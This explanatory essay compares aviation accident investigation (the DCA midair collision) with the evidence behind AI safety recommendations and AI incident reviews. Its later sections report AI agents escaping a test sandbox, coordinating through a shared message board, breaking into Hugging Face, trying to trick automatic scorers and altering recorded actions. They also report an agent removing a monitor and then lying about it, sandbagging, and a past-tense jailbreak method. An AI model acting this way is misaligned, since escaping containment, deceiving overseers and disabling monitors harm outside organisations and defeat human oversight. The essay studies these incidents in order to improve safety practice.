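Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) describes the sequence that investigators reconstructed. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that an airliner was "circling" to runway 33, but the crew missed that word because reception was poor. Five airliners were approaching in the dark. The crew said they could see the traffic and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind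 the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, although helicopters on that part of the route were supposed to stay below 200.

The NTSB published two urgent recommendations within six weeks, before it had established all of this, in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025). They were based on two kinds of evidence that did not depend on knowing what the crew had seen.

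A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent to runway 33. The route had no defined side boundaries, and a helicopter farther from the bank would pass even closer. The two aircraft could therefore nearly collide even if both crews followed the charts exactly.

The other was a record of earlier close encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial flights made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

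The Board asked the FAA to close that stretch of Route 4 whenever airliners were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, the opposite end of the same strip. It briefly considered the disruption this would cause. Closures would be infrequent because only 4% of arrivals and 5% of departures used these runways. But police, Coast Guard and government helicopters needed the corridor, and making them hover and wait would add to controllers' workload. In its second recommendation, the Board therefore asked for an alternative route.

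The FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport. On 14 March it removed the stretch from its charts, and it also banned the use of certain runways during the few helicopter operations it still allowed. In May the Board closed the first recommendation because the FAA had done more than it asked. The Board rated the FAA's response to the second acceptable but left it open because the FAA was still planning the new route.

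The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), supported the judgement made the previous March. Its statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route and the available data or act on earlier recommendations. The Board also cited too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter error. It issued 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

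### Near misses as a denominator

No airliner and helicopter had collided in the 944,179 operations before the accident. By the rule of three, the true collision rate could still have been as high as one in about 315,000 operations. At the airport's rate of about 24,000 operations a month, that would be one collision about every 13 months.

Near misses offer another way to think about the risk:

expected collisions = close encounters × chance that an encounter ends in a collision

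Near misses alone can't give a precise accident rate here, because nobody knows what fraction of them end in a collision. The closest kind of encounter happened about 2.2 times a month. If one in 200 ended in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every eight years, but if one in 2,000 did, it would be about every 76 years. The 85 encounters without a collision show only that the fraction was probably below 3.5%, which gives the same upper limit of one collision every 13 months.

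Near misses are more useful for showing where the danger is. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters caused 78 automatic instructions telling airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Two-thirds of the collision-avoidance alerts involving helicopters came at night, and in over half, the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit. Near misses can also show whether a remedy works. If the closest encounters continued at 2.2 a month, about 13 would occur in six months, so a count of zero in the six months after the route closed would be strong evidence that the closure had removed them. Collisions are so rare that counting them could take decades to show a benefit.

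The answer depends on what counts as a near miss. These are the figures that NTSB investigators gathered for encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport:

| Measure | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Within 1,000 feet, on the two main river routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 66 |
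| Within 500 feet, on the same routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 2.2 |
| Automatic avoidance instructions caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 1.6 |
| Close calls reported through airlines' voluntary programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Near misses in the Army's reporting system | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

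The largest figure overstates the danger because it includes planned passes in which pilots could see each other and kept apart. The smallest, the Army's count of zero reported near misses around the airport, is more misleading, because radar data showed that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. As with choking devices, the lack of reports was weak evidence of safety.

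An analyst who relied on the rate of avoidance instructions would have missed the hazard. The airport had 13.9 instructions of all kinds per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made it look safer than average. But the equipment does not give these instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and helicopters on Route 4 met landing airliners well below that height.

The data existed before the accident, but few people had put them together. Price, who led the safety data group, noted in her slides for the Board's meeting, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), that early estimates of the number of encounters conflicted and that an encounter had no standard definition. The Board has asked the FAA to develop standard measures. These would also guard against hindsight, since after an accident it is easy to find a threshold that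 makes the warning signs look obvious.

### Can one accident justify a new rule?

Critics object that investigations lead to new rules without proof that the rules work, and that a vivid accident draws attention away from the harm a remedy may do elsewhere. The best-known example followed the 1989 crash of an airliner at Sioux City, Iowa. Four small children aboard had no seats of their own, and one of them died. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require every child to be in a proper restraint, which for many families would mean buying another ticket.

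*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States. But some families would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying. If more than about 5% to 10% of families switched, extra deaths on the road would outnumber the lives saved in the air. This implies roughly four to eight extra road deaths a year if every family switched.

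The rule would also have cost too much, even if nobody switched to driving. Each extra dollar that a family paid per round trip would have added about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death, and the Transportation Department valued preventing a death at only about $3 million at the time. The FAA never adopted the rule, and when it dropped the idea in 2005, it cited the danger of diverting families to the roads.

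In a 2004 analysis, NTSB staff disputed the forecast, questioning whether enough families would switch to driving to raise road deaths. The NTSB also argued that small children deserve the same protection as every other passenger. The first objection has some merit, because Newman and colleagues modelled the switch rather than observing it. But neither side had measured what families would do, and even a small rise in road deaths would outweigh a benefit of 0.4 deaths prevented a year. The FAA's refusal was reasonable on that evidence. It could still encourage parents to use child seats, and airlines could offer them empty seats at no charge.

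The objection is much weaker against a remedy like the seaplane's lock ring, which costs little and gives nobody a reason to travel more dangerously. The closure of Route 4 is an intermediate case. It removed a known conflict but could have moved helicopters into another, so the request for an alternative route mattered. The Board would answer its critics better if it said, for each recommendation, what people might do differently and which near misses should become less common.

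The NTSB has not taken that approach to the 50 recommendations from the Washington collision. In July 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* insisted that all of them must be implemented to prevent another such accident. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the Board had opposed an earlier House bill partly because it did not require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The case for that equipment is good, because it could warn crews who cannot see each other in the dark. But one collision cannot show that all 50 measures are necessary, and the FAA had already removed the most important cause when it closed the route.

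## What evidence stands behind current AI safety recommendations?

Engineers could tell the NTSB what the seaplane's lock ring was for because somebody had designed it. AI companies know much less about their products. They train a general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. People who write AI safety advice therefore rely mainly on tests, a short record of incidents and experience with older kinds of software.

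### Who gives the advice, and with what force?

Most AI safety guidance is voluntary. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It recommends ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are models that use software tools and act with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models. The document uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident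 Response Practices*.

Government AI institutes test models and publish advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a guide to handling AI incidents, which it says is not a list of best practices. Industry groups also issue guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has aligned its framework for AI incidents with the same NIST cybersecurity guide that the US agencies used, so the same advice in the framework and the agencies' guidance does not amount to two independent findings.

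The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company following the code complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. The code's chapter on safety and security covers four legal duties: testing models for large-scale risks, reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. According to the European Commission, this chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

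Developers also write rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many contain if-then commitments, in which the company promises to add certain safeguards, such as limits on who can use a model, if the model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set. A company can rewrite its own framework, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

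### Three recommendations and the evidence for them

The US agencies recommend letting agents connect only to approved network addresses where possible, through a gateway that the company monitors. NIST, NSA and CISA say their practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide, SP 800-61. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices also draw on NIST's experience testing advanced models and on comments from members of its AI consortium.

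The cybersecurity guidance comes from experience with ordinary software, which does not look for ways around its restrictions. Some agents do, as several incidents in 2026 showed, and the agencies tell companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A NIST report on a May 2026 workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. One reason is that agents may act faster than people can react. This is a serious problem for advice on how staff should respond to incidents, but it matters less for the network restriction, because a blocked connection stops an agent for the same reason it stops a human intruder. The main uncertainty is whether the company has set up the block correctly.

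The EU code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that the requirement stayed in the code after discussions about removing it. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists exemptions for models "similarly safe" to a model that already complies and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The US practices also call for outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

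The EU requirement appears to rest mainly on expert judgement. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the people who led the drafting describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Outside testing makes sense because a company has an interest in passing its own tests. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders can notice different problems but often have limited access to the model. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world.

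Japan AISI's guide starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", so it advises organisations to prepare to detect and contain AI failures as well as prevent them. It argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61, the NIST document that the US agencies built on, do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. An organisation that cannot tell how far a failure has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. This reasoning from a mechanism makes sense, but it does not show how much damage the recommended controls would prevent. SP 800-61 can be sound advice about cyberattacks and still leave out much of what agents do, and NIST plans to update it.

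### What the evidence measures

Five kinds of evidence support most AI safety advice. The table's examples of capability tests, adversarial testing and incident reports come from Bengio and colleagues. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the workshop.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | How much damage attackers would do with it |
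| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | Researchers got past safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense | How often real users try this and cause harm |
| Studies of safeguards on test sets | A company counts how many requests on a fixed list its model refuses | Whether the model would refuse other requests |
| Incident reports | AI companies report that criminals have used AI tools in cyberattacks | How often this happens, and how often safeguards prevent it |
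| Expert judgement | More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents | Whether their expectations are right |

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their capability tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was reasonable given how severe the harm could be. But a novice with good instructions still needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how much these barriers hold people back.

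Incident reports are the only one of the five kinds of evidence that routinely records harm in use, and they are incomplete because companies often do not have to file them. The other four kinds are mostly indirect. For example, a company that wants to know how much harm a safeguard prevents usually measures how often the model produces forbidden text in a test, as a substitute for measuring the harm itself.

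Scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, can mislead when they substitute for direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or promoting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

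Test questions may also differ from what people ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. This shows the tests do not represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests to compare them with.

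### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a heart valve, an AI model may work differently when it is being measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some models have also done worse in tests than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging. A company could therefore miss a dangerous capability.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into the two groups. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that if it saw one test and one real conversation, it would pick out the test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92. These figures do not cover the newest models. They also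 show only that a model can recognise a test when asked, which does not prove that it will behave differently during a test when nobody asks.

A safety test could be much less informative if the model recognises the prompts as tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the prompts in a 520-prompt test and always behaves well on those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 104 prompts provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If none of them produces a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 2.8%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were informative. If the model recognises every prompt, a clean result sets no limit on the rate of harm in real use.

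### What does a clean test result show?

Even if models never recognised a test, a clean result would have limited value, and Kaur shows how to calculate it. Let p₁ be the rate of harmful responses if a model is too risky, and p₀ the lower rate if it is acceptable. When n prompts produce no harmful response, the odds that the model is too risky are multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A value of 1 means we learned nothing from the test, and a value near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

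AdvBench, a popular benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a risky model gives one harmful response in 1,000 and an acceptable model gives one in 2,000. The risky model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to pass every prompt (Λ = (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77). If a model passes all 520, someone who thought it 50% likely to be risky should still think it about 44% likely.

If both rates were ten times as high, Λ would be 0.073, and the same person's estimate should drop from 50% to about 7%. The benchmark is therefore good at ruling out frequent harms but not rare ones. A company needs about −ln(Λ)/(p₁ − p₀) prompts to reach a chosen value of Λ. The table gives exact figures, again assuming that an acceptable model produces half as many harmful responses as an unacceptable one.

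| Rate of harm in a risky model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |

The meaning of a single harmful response also depends on which rates are being compared. One harmful response in 520 raises the odds that a model is risky by a factor of 1.54 if the risky rate is one in 1,000 and the alternative is half that. If the risky rate is one in 100 and the alternative is again half that, the same result lowers those odds, because a risky model would have produced about five harmful responses.

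The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, that the scoring rule stays the same and that the two rates of harm are realistic. The first assumption often fails because test writers produce many prompts from one template. If the prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur had to assume the rates of harm because companies have published few estimates. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If all 520 responses are harmless, a company can be 95% confident that the rate of harm on such prompts is below 0.57%, but it cannot conclude that the model is safe.

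Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt. Suppose a team would break through the safeguards of 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. But if the team would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failure only cuts the odds by a third. A high success rate is not enough to show that red-teamers can tell risky models from acceptable ones. Kaur recommends trying the method first on a model that is known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

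### How much evidence should a rule need?

Governments have to decide what to require despite this limited evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes how organisations use several layers of safeguards because no single one is reliable.

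Advocates of "evidence-based AI policy" worry more about acting too early, because rules based on guesses could direct money and attention to the wrong dangers. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

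Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. Bengio and colleagues say this may make the training thresholds less effective.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring a high standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a new kind of disaster has no past cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes without a failure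 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

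In their main proposal, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting systems down.

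This argument is strongest for registration and incident reporting, which cost little and would supply information that almost everyone lacks. It is weaker for required risk assessments. If a law made companies run a 520-prompt test for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, the test would create a lot of paperwork but provide almost no evidence. On the objection about cost, Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome items. That shows the largest companies can afford them, but smaller developers may find it harder.

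The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, red-teaming, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role. Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should compel disclosure now, and how much evidence governments need before restricting what companies can do.

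### Stating how sure we are

Issuers could make these arguments easier to settle by saying how much confidence each recommendation deserves. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against AI systems and ways to limit them, which it says draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Readers can learn from this where the advice came from, but not which measures have the best support.

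Kaur wants companies to state before a test what rate of harm they are trying to detect, and afterwards to publish exact counts and the strongest claim the result supports. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Users would care about this rate because they receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not publish the counts needed to narrow the range.

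*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could use to score research papers. Under the code, researchers would need stronger evidence for a safety claim if the consequences of its being wrong would be severe or irreversible. A good score would mean that outsiders can check the claim, but it would not establish that the AI system is safe.

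In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded all ten papers alone. Still, the results suggest that researchers in this field admit uncertainty much more often than they have their conclusions independently tested.

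Some developers and researchers have also taken up the safety case, which aviation and nuclear engineers have long used to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Its evidence is that a red team tried to get such help and failed. The argument connecting the two needs at least three further claims:

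- The red team would probably have succeeded if the model had the capability.
- The model did not hide its abilities during the test.
- Customers will use the same version that the red team tested.

A company that reported only "no harmful outputs observed" could leave all three unstated. In a safety case, the company has to write them down, so a reviewer can see which ones have no evidence behind them. Writing them down does not strengthen the evidence, and a well-organised argument may persuade readers who would have doubted the test result on its own.

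Safety cases also suit AI less well than aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas AI developers may discover a new capability after release. Lee and colleagues point out that a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. They suggest continually updating the case with results from tests and monitoring. At a minimum, the case should specify the version it covers and which changes would require new tests.

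## How have AI incidents changed safety advice and practice?

Probably the best-documented AI accident so far happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI safety test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the agents copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

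### Who reviewed the attack?

OpenAI ran its own review of the incident, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited in two staff members from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

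At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts. Because OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, the reviewers could use them to study how agents attacked, but not to estimate what share of agents did. On the last visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

The terms were much narrower than those of an NTSB investigation. OpenAI set the dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. METR had proposed a broader inquiry after such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause, which could take weeks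 or months. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers caught several errors in their AI agents' work, including an analysis that missed a large amount of data, but could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

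### What the reviews found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active there, over 90% quickly joined.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it had trained its models to persist. Agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board.

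The two reviews explain the motive differently. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but it would leave the main motive in place if Wijk and colleagues are. The agents also feared that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

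The reviews also differ on whether agents altered the records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a recorded action differ from the one it took, always in small experiments. Both accounts could be true if the transcripts and the monitoring logs are separate records, but this needs to be confirmed because later safeguards depend on those logs.

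Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the same test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed two days later.

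Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, as the anaesthetists' ratings of identical cases showed. That is a better excuse for the message in May than for the discovery in July, because what was discovered was a serious security failure regardless of what happened next.

### Which practices changed, and did the changes work?

OpenAI announced changes in its August report and in two later posts, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Each of the main changes addresses a finding.

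| Finding | Change | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no direct internet access reached it through an internal service | Stricter isolation, and no live internet access during frontier training | Continual attempts by OpenAI's own models to break out, with no published success rate |
| Monitoring had concentrated on coding work, not on research runs | Automated monitors now cover training runs and tests of the most capable models | A replay of the July attack and one real incident |
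| Staff saw alerts and let the test continue | Staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | The same real incident |
| Training had rewarded cheating and the use of forbidden tools | Better training tasks and penalties for cheating | None |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on recorded activity from the attack. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach. This replay is a useful check but a weak test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors after studying this same attack. It cannot show how well they would detect something new. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as believing that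 the warning would have given staff time to intervene. That assumes staff would have acted on the warning, but they did not act on one in June.

A more informative test came on 20 September, when a network misconfiguration let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, about eleven and a half days had passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert that exposed them. This single case is direct evidence that OpenAI can now notice an escape much sooner, but also that its containment was still inadequate two months after the attack. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

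Monitors also fail if an agent can switch them off. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor from a user's code and then denied it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Another agent had suppressed automatic alerts to the security team. Neither case shows how often this happens, but both are reasons to keep monitoring controls where agents cannot reach them.

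The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test of safeguards that OpenAI already used in its products. In preliminary experiments, models were less than one hundredth as likely to attack outside systems when they had the product's instructions and software instead of the lighter research setup. However, OpenAI wrote the test after the incident and has not published the counts. Companies often turn safeguards off to measure a model's full abilities. The experiments suggest that they should at least check whether telling the model to stay within bounds would spoil the measurement.

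In September OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run in August.

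The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documentation should cover. Developers would check training tasks for flaws, track whether models recognise tests, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. They would also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues' findings help explain the last measure. The agents tried hard to disguise their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have exposed them early. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, models might learn to hide it.

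The guidelines do not cover models that employees or customers are already using. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions. A safety case protects people only if someone is prepared to reject it, and no outside body has the power to reject OpenAI's.

After finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in August 2026 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is clear without a trial that a test cannot cause a breach while it is halted, but evidence is needed to show whether the tests are safer when they restart.

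Critics doubt that the industry needed new advice. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the causes were both weak controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The critics have a strong case on containment, because limiting access and isolating systems are old recommendations. But those recommendations did not prepare staff for supposedly separate test runs to start working together, and OpenAI's response leaders missed the significance of the message board when they first had evidence of it.

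### Ten runs out of 122

Incident reports usually leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a study that included them. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

Because the problem's rate is known (8.2% of 122 runs), researchers can test whether a precaution reduces it. If the true rate stayed at 8.2%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 35 runs in a row without the problem, so a safeguard that eliminated it could be detected in about 35 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halved the rate, researchers would need about 530 runs with it and 530 without it, which is still far easier to arrange than a trial of anti-choking devices.

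The rate applies only to the models, tasks, tools and safeguards in that test. In OpenAI's experiment, different instructions and software changed the rate of attacks a hundredfold, so a rate from one setting may be a poor guide to another. Counting unsanctioned actions also treats trivial and serious breaches of the rules alike.

Runs may not be independent either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 6% joined the main message board, but nearly all of those already active there joined the attack once it began. A rate measured on agents working separately could therefore badly underestimate how often they misbehave when they find one another.

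### Teenagers and chatbots

Advice about teenagers and chatbots has changed mainly because of individual deaths. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. Other families have brought similar cases. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

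The American Psychological Association (APA) issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025. The APA asked developers to protect young users from manipulative or unhealthy simulated relationships and urged schools to teach pupils how AI works. Because there were few studies of chatbots, it relied heavily on research into adolescent development and on experience with social media. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had gone further that April, advising that nobody under 18 should use AI companions after its testers had posed as teenagers and received harmful replies.

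Companies then added restrictions. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The next month it reported that an updated model had followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. These percentages measure a substitute outcome, the model's replies. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, but no study showing that the restriction would help.

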